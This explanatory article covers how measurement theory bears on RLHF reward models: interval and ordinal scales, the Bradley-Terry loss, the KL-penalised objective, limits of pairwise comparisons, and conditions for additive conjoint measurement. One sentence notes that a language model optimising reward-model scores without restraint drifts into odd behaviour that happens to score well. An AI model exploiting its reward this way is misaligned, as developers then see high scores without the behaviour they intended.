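# Measuring human preference for AI outputs on an interval scale, from judgements on several attributes

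## What is an interval scale of preference, and why does reward modelling need one?

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. An interval scale of preference would assign a number to each option a person chooses among, so that a difference of 4 meant twice as much improvement as a difference of 2. In the twentieth century, psychologists and economists worked out the conditions under which such numbers exist. This now matters in practice for AI because developers train language models to increase a number that represents human preference, and the outcome of the training depends on how far apart the numbers are.

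### How developers train and use a reward model

The procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human judgements of its outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives each response to a prompt a single number. Finally, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

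Most of the judgements are comparisons. A rater (a person who compares or scores AI outputs) sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. Some interfaces also record how much better it is. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's model Claude, on which raters could mark one response as slightly or very much better than the other. He reports that almost everyone reduces such answers to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training.

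The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. For each comparison the training algorithm tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the other's, the loss is about 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the algorithm pushes the two rewards towards the right order. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which equates the gap between two rewards with the log-odds that a rater picks one output over the other. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as Lambert points out. Since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, adding a different constant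 for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either.

The method rests on an old and contested idea, that any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this idea through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to Frank Ramsey's 1931 work on belief and preference, and identify it as an assumption that RLHF inherited. They chose the name "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation better than it describes an accurate picture of human values. Such a target need not be a measurement, but how developers optimise for it determines what properties the numbers must have, and measurement theory has precise terms for those properties.

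### Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its final report, in 1940, recorded no agreement, largely because the members disagreed about what "measurement" meant. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a solution in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). He classified scales by how one can change their numbers and still use the scale for its purpose. Three of his types matter here.

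| Scale | Permitted transformations | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Order and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Length, weight | Order, ratios of differences and ratios of values |

Numbers on a scale carry more information when fewer changes to them are permitted. If we know only which minerals scratch which others, we can replace the hardness numbers 1, 2, 3 with 1, 50, 51. When we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we can choose only a new unit and a new zero.

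*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) formalises this by separating two problems. The first is to show that numbers can represent the observations, so that a relation such as "greater than" holds among the numbers exactly when the corresponding relation holds among the things being measured. The second is to find every other assignment of numbers that works equally well. The answer to the second problem determines the scale type. It also leads to a test for statements about scale values, under which a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under all permitted transformations of the numbers in it.

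Their examples use temperature. "The mean maximum temperature in January was higher than in February" passes the test on an interval scale because changing the unit and the zero affects both means alike. "Today's maximum and yesterday's add up to more than tomorrow's" fails because moving the zero can change whether it is true. With readings of 1, 2 and 2, the sum is larger, since 3 exceeds 2. Moving the zero up by one degree changes the readings to 0, 1 and 1, and the sum is no longer larger. Whether interval-scale numbers may be added therefore depends on the whole statement in which the sum appears.

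The comparisons that matter for reward models are between mean rewards, and an ordinal scale does not support them. Suppose that three responses to a prompt have rewards 0, 1 and 3. One language model always gives the middle response, and another gives the worst or the best with equal chance. The second model has the higher mean reward, 1.5 against 1. Now take the square root of every reward. An ordinal scale permits this change because it preserves the order of the responses, but the rewards are now 0, 1 and about 1.73. The second model's mean drops to about 0.87, below the first model's mean of 1. On an ordinal scale, then, which model has the higher mean reward depends on which of the permitted sets of numbers we use. An interval scale permits only changes that replace each reward r with ar + b, where a is positive. The second model's mean then becomes 1.5a + b and the first model's becomes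 a + b, so the second model's mean is always higher.

Stevens tolerated breaches of his own rule. He thought most scales in psychology were ordinal, but he saw no use in outlawing means on them, since researchers who computed them often got fruitful results. He added that such means are in error to the extent that successive steps on the scale differ in size. One could defend reward models on similar grounds, because developers have trained useful assistants with them. That defence is reasonable, but it gives no way to choose between two sets of rewards that rank outputs the same way, and training on one can produce a different model from training on the other. Treating rewards as an interval scale makes a claim about the preferences themselves. As Narens (1981) observed, anyone who assumes a scale type for a variable implicitly makes empirical assumptions about it.

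### What the training objective does with the numbers

In the last step of RLHF, developers do not maximise mean reward alone. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint drifts into odd behaviour that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

mean reward − β × (departure from the reference model).

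The reference model is the language model as it stood before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model departs from it. This is the average, over responses the trained model produces, of the logarithm of the trained model's probability for the response divided by the reference model's probability. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing.

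This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by β and rearranging turns the problem into one of minimising the divergence between the trained model and a particular probability distribution. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two coincide, so the best model is that distribution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the reference model, π is the trained model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, so the trained model's odds of y₁ against y₂ are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

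Differences in reward therefore determine how often the trained model gives each response. With the rewards 0, 1 and 3 again, β = 1, and a reference model that gives the three responses equally often, the trained model gives them about 4%, 11% and 84% of the time. Taking the square roots of the rewards changes these figures to about 11%, 29% and 60%. Changing β cannot restore the original percentages, because β rescales all the steps between rewards by the same factor, while the square roots change their proportions. The step from the middle response to the best was twice the step from the worst to the middle, and is now about 0.73 times as large.

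Changing the zero of the reward scale, by contrast, does not affect the probabilities. If one adds a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, Z(x) changes by the matching factor and cancels the effect. Changing the unit does not affect them either, provided that β is rescaled by the same factor, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. For example, rewards of 0, 2 and 6 with β = 2 give the same model as rewards of 0, 1 and 3 with β = 1. If β stayed at 1, the doubled rewards would give a more extreme model. An interval scale allows both the zero and the unit to change in this way, but whoever sets β has to know the unit.

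### Why orderings within prompts cannot identify the best model

The examples so far have concerned one prompt, but a language model answers many, and training it requires choosing which answers to improve at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the usual comparisons lack the information needed to make this choice.

They illustrate it with three prompts. On the first, model A avoids a critical medical error that model B makes. On the other two, B is slightly better, with improvements comparable to tidier spelling or style. B therefore wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, A is far better overall, by 100 to 0.4. A data set of wins and losses can't distinguish this case from one in which the first difference was worth only 0.3 and B was better overall.

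Whitfill and Slocum build a general theorem on this. They describe a language model as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and they suppose that someone has a preference over whole models. Developers can reach only the feasible models, which are those close enough to the reference model and within the capacity of the network. Whitfill and Slocum treat the penalty of the previous section as such a limit, which is a standard equivalence in optimisation. The data are any number of comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better. According to the theorem, no algorithm that uses only such data can output the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every possible set of feasible models.

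The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1, the second is better on prompt 2, and they don't otherwise differ. Two evaluators agree about each individual prompt, so they produce identical comparisons. But one cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. An algorithm given these comparisons returns the same model in both cases, so it returns the wrong model for one of the evaluators.

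Developers need more than the order of responses because the feasible models are limited, and improving the response to one prompt can worsen the response to another. If they could have any model they liked, they could take the top-ranked response to every prompt, and order would suffice. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 validation examples individually. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. This is evidence that training makes trade-offs between prompts, but it is a poor guide to how large they are, because a higher loss does not necessarily mean a worse answer and this was one run on a small sample.

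The theorem is also a worst-case result. It rules out an algorithm that is right for every preference, but an algorithm could still be right for most preferences that developers actually hold, for instance because small and large improvements happen to be spread evenly over prompts. However, the data an ordinal method collects cannot show whether the method is right for a given preference.

### One unit, and a free zero for each prompt

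The same paper contains a result about how much freedom remains once the preference over models is known. Suppose that this preference meets four conditions. It is complete (any two models can be ranked, ties included), transitive, continuous, and independent in a sense explained below. Then there are rewards r(x, y) such that the evaluator prefers whichever model has the larger total

Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) · r(x, y),

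that is, the expected reward on each prompt, summed over prompts. Whitfill and Slocum obtain this by noticing that the mathematics is that of a known theorem on choice under uncertainty, with prompts in the place of unknown states of the world and responses in the place of outcomes.

Two sets of rewards r and r′ represent the same preference exactly when

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

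Both totals are linear, meaning that the total for a blend of two models is the same blend of their totals. If the two totals rank all models alike, one must be an increasing function of the other, and because both are linear, that function must be a straight line with some slope a. The straight line must still hold when only the response to a single prompt changes, so r′ − a·r must be the same for every response to that prompt. This common value is b(x).

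The factor a does not depend on the prompt, but b does. The rewards therefore share one unit across all prompts, but each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. By the test of Suppes and Zinnes, "correcting this medical answer is worth 500 times as much as fixing that spelling mistake" is meaningful, because both sides of the comparison are differences within a prompt. "This answer about medicine is better than that poem" is not meaningful, because moving one prompt's zero can reverse it. The arbitrary zeros do not affect training, because comparisons between responses to one prompt never involve them and Z(x) absorbs them in the exact solution above.

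The hard part is finding a unit common to all prompts, as the impossibility proof shows. Whitfill and Slocum define the preference on a single prompt over probability distributions of responses, not just over the responses themselves. Their two evaluators therefore agree about gambles between responses to the same prompt, which is enough to give each prompt its own interval scale, but they still disagree about which model is best. Separate interval scales are not enough if their units are unrelated. In the medical example, dividing the first prompt's scores by 1,000 would turn 100 into 0.1, and A would lose. The common unit must also account for how often each prompt occurs, because the total adds up prompts without weighting them. A trivial flaw in an answer that a million users see may outweigh a serious flaw in an answer that nobody sees.

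Training on comparisons puts all prompts on one numerical scale, but the scale's unit comes from the odds that one response is chosen over another, as the Bradley-Terry model prescribes. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much money they would pay for the better response. They still rescaled these amounts before training to match the spread of the Bradley-Terry rewards, so that the penalty would have equal weight in both methods.

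### What the argument assumes

All of this concerns one evaluator. Whitfill and Slocum take the preference over models to be the developer's, and say explicitly that they are not combining different people's preferences. The data come from many raters who disagree, so there is the further problem of putting their judgements on one scale. Assuming a single evaluator strengthens the impossibility theorem, because comparisons are insufficient even when that evaluator never errs, but it restricts the positive result.

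The independence axiom is the more debatable condition. It requires that if an evaluator prefers model A to model B, she also prefers a blend of A and a third model C to a blend of B and C in the same proportion. Together with the other axioms, it makes value additive over prompts, so a better response to one prompt is worth the same whatever the model answers elsewhere. A developer who cares about consistency violates the axiom. Suppose she wants the assistant to be formal on both of two prompts or casual on both, and dislikes any mixture. A sum of separate values cannot express this, because a formal second answer would need a higher value than a casual one when the first answer is formal, and a lower value when the first is casual.

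Lambert is more sceptical about the whole set of axioms. He argues that RLHF relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which derives a single utility function from completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and that essentially none of these hold for the preferences developers collect. Preferences change during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular for complicated choices. This objection is weaker against Whitfill and Slocum, because their axioms describe a developer's considered ranking of models rather than raters' snap judgements. It still has some force, because nobody observes that ranking directly, and Whitfill and Slocum themselves note that a rater might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots is preferable.

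Their uniqueness theorem implies that a preference ordering over models determines a scale with a common unit, even though the ordering records only which of two models is better and never by how much. This is possible because the things being ordered are composites, so a gain in one part can be weighed against a loss in another. Stevens had held that an interval scale needs an operation for judging intervals equal. Suppes and Zinnes dropped that requirement and asked only that all the admissible assignments of numbers differ in nothing but unit and zero. A single response is also a composite, with some degree of correctness, some degree of clarity and a certain length, and a rater who accepts a longer answer because it is more accurate is already trading one attribute for another.

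## What must judgements on several attributes satisfy to yield an interval scale?

Additive conjoint measurement uses trade-offs of this kind to derive an interval scale from a person's ranking of options that differ on two or more attributes. She doesn't have to say how much better one option is than another. But her ranking has to meet certain conditions, and some plausible ways of judging AI outputs break them.

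We measure a rod's length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end beside it and counting them, as Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. We can't join two answers this way to get one that is twice as good, so the theory of conjoint measurement had to replace this procedure. *Fundamental Measurement* quotes the physicist Norman Campbell, who held in 1920 that only properties with a physical process of addition, such as length and weight, can be measured perfectly.

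In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu found a way to measure without physical addition, in the paper since reprinted as *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013). The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently found another in 1964. Both methods use one attribute to measure another. If a rater would give up as much clarity to remove a first factual error as to remove a second, the two corrections are worth the same to her. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, suggest that this work did more than any other to persuade psychologists that fundamental measurement did not require physical addition. The standard treatment is the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*, by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971).

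### The additive representation and its conditions

Write (a, x) for an answer with correctness a and clarity x. An additive representation gives each level of correctness a number f(a) and each level of clarity a number g(x), such that a rater finds (a, x) at least as good as (b, y) exactly when

f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y).

These numbers, called part-worths, are what each level of each attribute adds to the sum. They need not be proportional to any physical quantity. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine someone who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jackets to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. No fixed value per garment explains both choices, but part-worths of 5 for three pairs of trousers, 6 for six pairs, and 4 for three jackets do.

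An additive representation exists only if the ranking is a weak order, meaning that the rater can compare any two answers, with ties allowed, and her comparisons are transitive. Bouyssou and Pirlot call such requirements an idealisation even for rods, because an imprecise observer may judge two slightly different rods equally long. Similarly, a rater may see no difference between answers of 200 and 205 words, or of 205 and 210, and still prefer 200 words to 210, which violates transitivity.

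Independence requires that a rater order any two levels of correctness the same way at every level of clarity, and any two levels of clarity the same way at every level of correctness. If (a, x) is at least as good as (b, x), then (a, y) must be at least as good as (b, y) for every level of clarity y. Luce and Suppes plot preference against one attribute, with a separate curve for each level of the other, and independence holds if and only if the curves do not cross. They add that independence cannot be sufficient for an additive representation, because if it were, any set of non-crossing curves could be turned into parallel straight lines by stretching the axes.

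What independence leaves out is a condition on trade-offs, double cancellation:

if (a, x) is at least as good as (b, y), and (c, y) is at least as good as (a, z), then (c, x) is at least as good as (b, z).

The first comparison means that raising correctness from b to a is worth at least as much as raising clarity from x to y. The second means that raising correctness from a to c is worth at least as much as raising clarity from y to z. Together they require that raising correctness from b to c is worth at least as much as raising clarity from x to z. The condition gets its name because f(a) and g(y) appear on both sides when we add the two inequalities between sums, so they cancel. Luce and Suppes state the version with "equally good" in place of "at least as good", which is known as the Thomsen condition.

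The last two conditions are solvability and the Archimedean condition. Solvability requires that if an answer is worse than some target when its clarity is low and better when its clarity is high, then at some clarity in between it is exactly as good as the target. The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely large and infinitely small differences. It uses a standard sequence, a series of levels of one attribute in which each step is worth the same fixed change in another. Enough steps must exceed any given difference, however small the steps are, unless the attribute runs out of levels first.

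Any ranking that has an additive representation must be a weak order and satisfy independence, double cancellation and the Archimedean condition, because sums of real numbers have these properties. It doesn't have to satisfy solvability. For example, a ranking of nine answers can fit a sum perfectly without any ties, so that no answer exactly matches another. Theorists assume solvability because it makes the proof work, but it is a demanding assumption for attributes with few levels. An answer either cites a source or doesn't, so nobody can adjust that attribute until two answers are exactly equal.

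### A ranking that no sum can fit

Suppose a rater ranks nine answers to one prompt, covering three levels of correctness and three of clarity. The best answer gets rank 9 and the worst rank 1.

| | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low correctness | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium correctness | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| High correctness | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks in the table rise along every row and down every column. More correctness is therefore always better at any fixed level of clarity, and vice versa, so independence holds.

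Now compare some of the trade-offs:

- Medium correctness with low clarity (rank 3) beats low correctness with medium clarity (rank 2).
- High correctness with medium clarity (rank 8) beats medium correctness with high clarity (rank 7).
- Low correctness with high clarity (rank 5) beats high correctness with low clarity (rank 4).

The first comparison implies that going from low to medium is worth more in correctness than in clarity, and the second implies the same for going from medium to high. Going from low to high should therefore also be worth more in correctness, but the third comparison implies that it is worth more in clarity.

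No choice of part-worths can repair this. Call the correctness part-worths f₁, f₂ and f₃, from low to high, and the clarity part-worths g₁, g₂ and g₃. The three comparisons require

f₂ + g₁ > f₁ + g₂,
f₃ + g₂ > f₂ + g₃,
f₁ + g₃ > f₃ + g₁.

Each of the six part-worths appears once on the left and once on the right, so adding the three lines gives a number greater than itself, which is impossible.

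If the rater swapped ranks 4 and 5, the conflict would disappear. Correctness part-worths of 0, 5 and 8 and clarity part-worths of 0, 4 and 6 would reproduce her whole ranking. Double cancellation is a fairly weak test on a table of this size. If more of either attribute is always better, there are 42 ways to rank the nine answers without ties. Only six of them violate double cancellation, so a rater who picked one of the 42 at random would pass six times in seven. Each of the six contains the conflict above or its mirror image, and they differ otherwise only in where the middle answer ranks.

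In a larger table, such as one with four levels of each attribute, a ranking can satisfy double cancellation but violate triple cancellation, a longer condition of the same kind. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott set out the whole series of such conditions for finite tables. Solvability is useful partly because it removes the need for the longer conditions.

### What the theorem guarantees

If a ranking of answers on two attributes that both matter satisfies all five conditions, it has an additive representation. Luce and Suppes also state how much freedom remains. Another pair of functions f′ and g′ represents the same ranking if and only if

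f′ = r·f + s and g′ = r·g + t, with r > 0.

The constants s and t can differ, so each attribute has its own arbitrary zero, and it is not meaningful to say "this answer is more correct than it is clear". The factor r is the same in both equations, so the attributes share one unit, and it is meaningful to say "this gain in correctness is worth twice that gain in clarity". If we doubled only the correctness part-worths in the repaired table, to 0, 10 and 16, medium correctness with low clarity would go from 5 to 10 and overtake low correctness with high clarity, which would still score 6. Whitfill and Slocum's result for whole models has the same form, with prompts in place of attributes.

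A small table does not fix the numbers this precisely. The repaired ranking also fits correctness part-worths of 0, 11 and 15 with clarity part-worths of 0, 10 and 12. The first step in correctness is then worth 2.75 times the second, compared with about 1.67 times on the earlier numbers, so the ranking does not determine whether the first step is worth more than double the second. Bouyssou and Pirlot find the same problem with five rods when an experimenter can join only some of the pairs. Two sets of lengths fit all her observations. In one set, rods 2 and 3 together are exactly as long as rods 1 and 4 together, and in the other they are longer.

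Exact ties narrow the choice of scale because a judgement that two answers are equally good gives an equation, while a judgement that one is better gives only an inequality. A three-by-three table has six part-worths, three for each attribute. The zero for each attribute and the shared unit are arbitrary, so three independent equations are needed to determine the rest. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons determines the scale in this sense. In the full theorem, solvability guarantees as many exact ties as the proof requires, which is how an ordering can determine the sizes of differences.

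The resulting scale also depends on our choice to add part-worths. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that we can replace the sum with a product. Let V be the sum of an answer's part-worths and define W = exp(V). W ranks all answers exactly as V does, but it is a product, because exp(f + g) = exp(f) · exp(g). V is unique up to its zero and unit only among additive representations. If we required a product instead, the same judgements would give us W, whose differences have different proportions from those of V.

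Switching from V to W can reverse which of two language models has the higher mean, just as taking square roots of the rewards did earlier. Luce and Suppes discuss a similar pair of representations from utility theory and conclude that the right one depends on the question being asked. Additive conjoint measurement measures trade-offs between attributes. Mean reward depends on how a person weighs one chance of a good answer against another, which is why Whitfill and Slocum began with preferences between probability distributions. If the scale that is right for averaging is also a sum over the attributes, it can differ from the conjoint scale only in zero and unit, because additive representations are unique up to those two choices. That it is such a sum is an additional assumption, which rankings of individual answers cannot test.

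### Three or more attributes

AI outputs usually differ in more than two ways. Luce and Suppes note that the theory becomes simpler with at least three attributes, because the Thomsen condition then follows from the other assumptions. But independence must hold for groups of attributes as well as single ones. For example, if the attributes are correctness, clarity and detail, the rater's preferences between combinations of correctness and clarity must not depend on the level of detail the answers share. The same must hold for the other two pairs.

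Write (a, x, u) for an answer with correctness a, clarity x and detail u, and write ~ for "equally good". Suppose that (a, x, u) ~ (b, y, u) and (c, y, u) ~ (a, z, u). We want to show that (c, x, u) ~ (b, z, u).

1. By solvability, find a level of detail w that makes up for a change in correctness from c to a, so that (c, y, u) ~ (a, y, w). Both answers have clarity y. Independence lets us replace it with x on both sides, so (c, x, u) ~ (a, x, w).
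2. In (a, x, u) ~ (b, y, u), both answers have detail u. Replace it with w, so (a, x, w) ~ (b, y, w).
3. Both (a, z, u) and (a, y, w) are as good as (c, y, u), so they are as good as each other. Both have correctness a. Replace it with b, so (b, z, u) ~ (b, y, w).

Taken in order, these show that (c, x, u) is as good as (a, x, w), which is as good as (b, y, w), which is as good as (b, z, u). Detail thus serves as a common measure for the other two attributes. The argument works only if detail matters to the rater, since otherwise no level w could compensate for a change in correctness. This is why theorists count only the attributes that affect preference. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), which applies the theory to people who care about one another's interests, adds double cancellation when a person considers only her own interests and those of one other person.

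Independence of each single attribute is not enough for an additive representation. Suppose a rater scores answers by correctness + clarity × detail, with all values positive, because clarity matters more in a longer explanation. Raising any one attribute always raises the score, so each attribute is independent on its own. But an answer with correctness 3 and clarity 1 scores higher than one with correctness 1 and clarity 2 if both have detail 1 (4 to 3), and lower if both have detail 3 (6 to 7). The trade-off between correctness and clarity depends on detail, so no additive representation exists.

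### A machine-checked proof from 2026

In the preprint *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) wrote part of the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their main claim is that double cancellation does not follow from weak order, solvability in its usual restricted form, the Archimedean condition and "tradeoff consistency". They present a counter-model that is supposed to satisfy all four conditions and violate double cancellation.

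Whether this can be true depends on what tradeoff consistency means. The term comes from Peter Wakker's work on additive representations, and roughly requires that a step between two levels has the same value however one measures it. Strong versions of this requirement, combined with the other structural conditions, imply an additive representation, which implies double cancellation. Li and colleagues describe Wakker's theorem as constructing additive representations from almost the same list of assumptions. The claim is therefore false if they assume a strong version, and may be true but less informative if they assume a weak one. The preprint never defines the term, so a reader would have to find the definition in the accompanying code.

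The counter-model raises a more serious doubt. According to the preprint, it has an additive representation, and a later section reports a checked proof that double cancellation holds whenever such a representation exists. The counter-model must therefore satisfy double cancellation. Lean instead verified that the steps of a standard sequence in this model are evenly spaced and so do not fill the line. The same is true of the millimetre marks on a ruler, and it has no bearing on cancellation. A proof assistant guarantees that a theorem follows from its formal definitions, but not that the abstract describes the theorem correctly.

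In their preprint, Li and colleagues also report a separate model with three attributes in which each attribute on its own satisfies independence but double cancellation fails. They report that, in their setting, double cancellation is equivalent to a condition on blocks of attributes. Both findings agree with the older theory, in which cancellation follows from independence only if independence holds for groups of attributes. The preprint's version of Wakker's theorem assumes the cancellation condition, so it gives no new way to derive an additive scale.

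### Interactions that rescaling removes, and those it does not

The conditions also help to separate interactions that can be removed by rescaling the scores from those that cannot. Suppose a rater values clarity only when an answer is correct. She scores a correct answer 20 if it is clear and 10 if it is unclear, and every incorrect answer 0. Independence fails because she prefers the clear answer when both are correct but not when both are wrong. If she thinks a clear wrong answer misleads more people, she even prefers the unclear one when both are wrong. Independence concerns only the order of the answers, so no rescaling that preserves this order can restore it.

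Now suppose that she keeps a slight preference for clarity in wrong answers, and scores them 2 if clear and 1 if unclear. Clarity still seems to interact strongly with correctness, since it adds 10 points to a correct answer and only 1 to a wrong one. But every score is now a product of two positive numbers, 1 or 10 for correctness and 1 or 2 for clarity. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, so the four scores become 0, 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00, and clarity adds 0.69 whether the answer is correct or wrong. Her ranking therefore fits an additive representation, and the apparent interaction came from her choice of numbers.

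Rescaling can also remove diminishing returns. Suppose an answer contains two explanations, each with an independent 0.5 chance of making the reader understand. One explanation gives a success rate of 0.5 and both give 0.75, so the second seems to be worth half as much as the first. If we replace the success rate p with −ln(1 − p), each explanation adds 0.69. Luce and Suppes use the same transformation for utilities that combine as U + U′ − δUU′, where δ is a constant.

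Bouyssou and Pirlot respond to the objection that an additive model is arbitrary and restrictive by arguing, roughly, that the analyst chooses the part-worths so that they add. This answers the objection for interactions that rescaling removes, but not for those that appear in the preference order itself. It also doesn't settle whether to average the rescaled numbers, because a rescaling such as taking logarithms changes the ratios of differences.

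For the remaining interactions there are polynomial rules, which combine attributes by multiplication as well as addition. Tversky (1967) posed the general problem. Given only the order of the joint effects, and a hypothesis about how the factors combine, find values for the factors that reproduce that order. For three attributes, the two simplest rules that mix the operations are

(correctness + clarity) × relevance, and
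correctness + (clarity × detail).

Under the first rule, an answer with relevance 0 is worthless however correct and clear it is. If relevance is always positive, the trade-off between correctness and clarity does not depend on it, but the trade-off between correctness and relevance depends on clarity. Under the second rule, the one from the earlier example, the trade-off between clarity and detail is the same at every level of correctness, but the trade-off between correctness and clarity depends on detail. In both cases, only one of the three pairs of attributes has a trade-off that is independent of the remaining attribute. This pattern rules out a sum, and further cancellation conditions distinguish the two rules.

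Multiplication also reduces the freedom to choose a zero. Under the first rule, adding 1 to every correctness value adds each answer's relevance to its total. Highly relevant answers gain more than barely relevant ones, so their order can change. Under a purely additive rule, the same shift would not change the order.

Products can also represent reversals, such as the preference of the developer who wanted the answers to two prompts to match in tone. If formal counts as 1 and casual as −1, the product is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, which gives the right order. The standard theory covers rules that one can split repeatedly into sums or products of parts with no attribute in common. This excludes some interactions, such as AB + BC + AC, where each letter stands for the value of one attribute.

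### When no gain in style can offset a loss of safety

Some preferences satisfy independence and double cancellation but still cannot be represented on an additive scale. Suppose a rater ranks answers by safety and considers style only to break ties. Philosophers and economists call this lexical priority. The rater always prefers more of either attribute, but no improvement in style makes up for any loss of safety.

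A rater who prefers any gain in safety to any improvement in style violates the Archimedean condition if style can improve without end. If each in a series of style improvements is worth the same amount c, measured by the clarity the rater would give up for it, then n improvements are worth n·c. A gain in safety would have to be worth more than n·c for every n, and no real number is that large.

If safety always takes priority over style and varies finely enough, the ranking cannot be represented by adding a value for safety to a value for style, even when style has only two levels. Suppose the better style is worth c more than the worse one. Every gain in safety, however slight, must then be worth more than c. Between any two levels of safety we could place a thousand others, which divide the distance into more than a thousand gains, so the whole distance must be worth more than 1,000c.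 The same argument works with any number of levels, so the distance has no finite value. A pair of numbers can still represent the ranking if we compare safety first and look at style only when safety is equal.

The obstacle disappears when each attribute has only a few fixed levels. Bouyssou and Pirlot recall that any complete and transitive ranking of a finite or countably infinite set of options has a numerical representation. If safety and style have three levels each, the lexical order even has an additive representation. Safety part-worths of 0, 10 and 20 with style part-worths of 0, 1 and 2 reproduce it exactly. A developer who sorts answers into three grades of safety can therefore fit a sum to lexical judgements and see no sign of a problem.

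But the judgements don't determine how large the safety part-worths should be. Values of 0, 3 and 6 give the same order, because the least stylish answer at one grade of safety still scores one point more than the most stylish answer at the grade below. The choice has a large effect on training. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives two such answers equally often, the trained model would give the safer one about 3,000 times as often as the other under the first set of part-worths, and less than 3 times as often under the second.

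## How is the scale built from comparisons?

The most direct method is to build a standard sequence. Suppose a rater judges answers by how many factual errors they contain and by whether they are muddled or clear. We can use the change from muddled to clear as a fixed unit for measuring errors.

### Measuring errors in steps of clarity

We first show the rater a clear answer with 6 errors and ask how many errors a muddled answer can have and still be as good. She says 3. We then ask the same question about a clear answer with 3 errors, and she says 1. Finally, she judges a clear answer with 1 error to be as good as a muddled answer with none.

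Write f(n) for the part-worth of having n errors, and c for the amount by which the part-worth of "clear" exceeds that of "muddled". Each tie equates two sums. Rearranging them gives

f(3) − f(6) = c,
f(1) − f(3) = c,
f(0) − f(1) = c.

So 6, 3, 1 and 0 errors are equally spaced in value. Removing three errors from an answer with six is worth as much to her as removing the last error. A count of errors would have made the first improvement three times as large as the second.

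We can now choose a zero for each attribute and a unit for both. Let 6 errors and "muddled" each have a part-worth of 0, and let c be 1. The totals are then:

| | 6 errors | 3 errors | 1 error | 0 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Clear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

We can place a third level of clarity, "polished", on the scale by finding how many errors offset the improvement from "clear". Suppose the rater finds a polished answer with 3 errors as good as a clear answer with none. The clear answer has a total of 4, so the polished one does too. Having 3 errors contributes 1 to that total, so "polished" contributes 3. Going from clear to polished is therefore worth twice as much as going from muddled to clear.

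These numbers predict a judgement we haven't asked the rater for. A polished answer with 6 errors and a muddled answer with none both total 3, so she should find them equally good. This is an instance of the Thomsen condition. If she prefers one of the two answers, no additive scale fits her judgements.

*Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) describes the general technique, called a matching question. The respondent sees two options, each described by two attributes, with three of the four levels fixed, and supplies the fourth. In the paper's example, a car with a range of 200 km costs €30,000, and respondents state the price at which a car with a range of 400 km would be equally attractive. One person says €34,000 and another says €43,000. Whitfill and Slocum's question about how much a rater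 would pay for the better response works the same way, with money as the second attribute.

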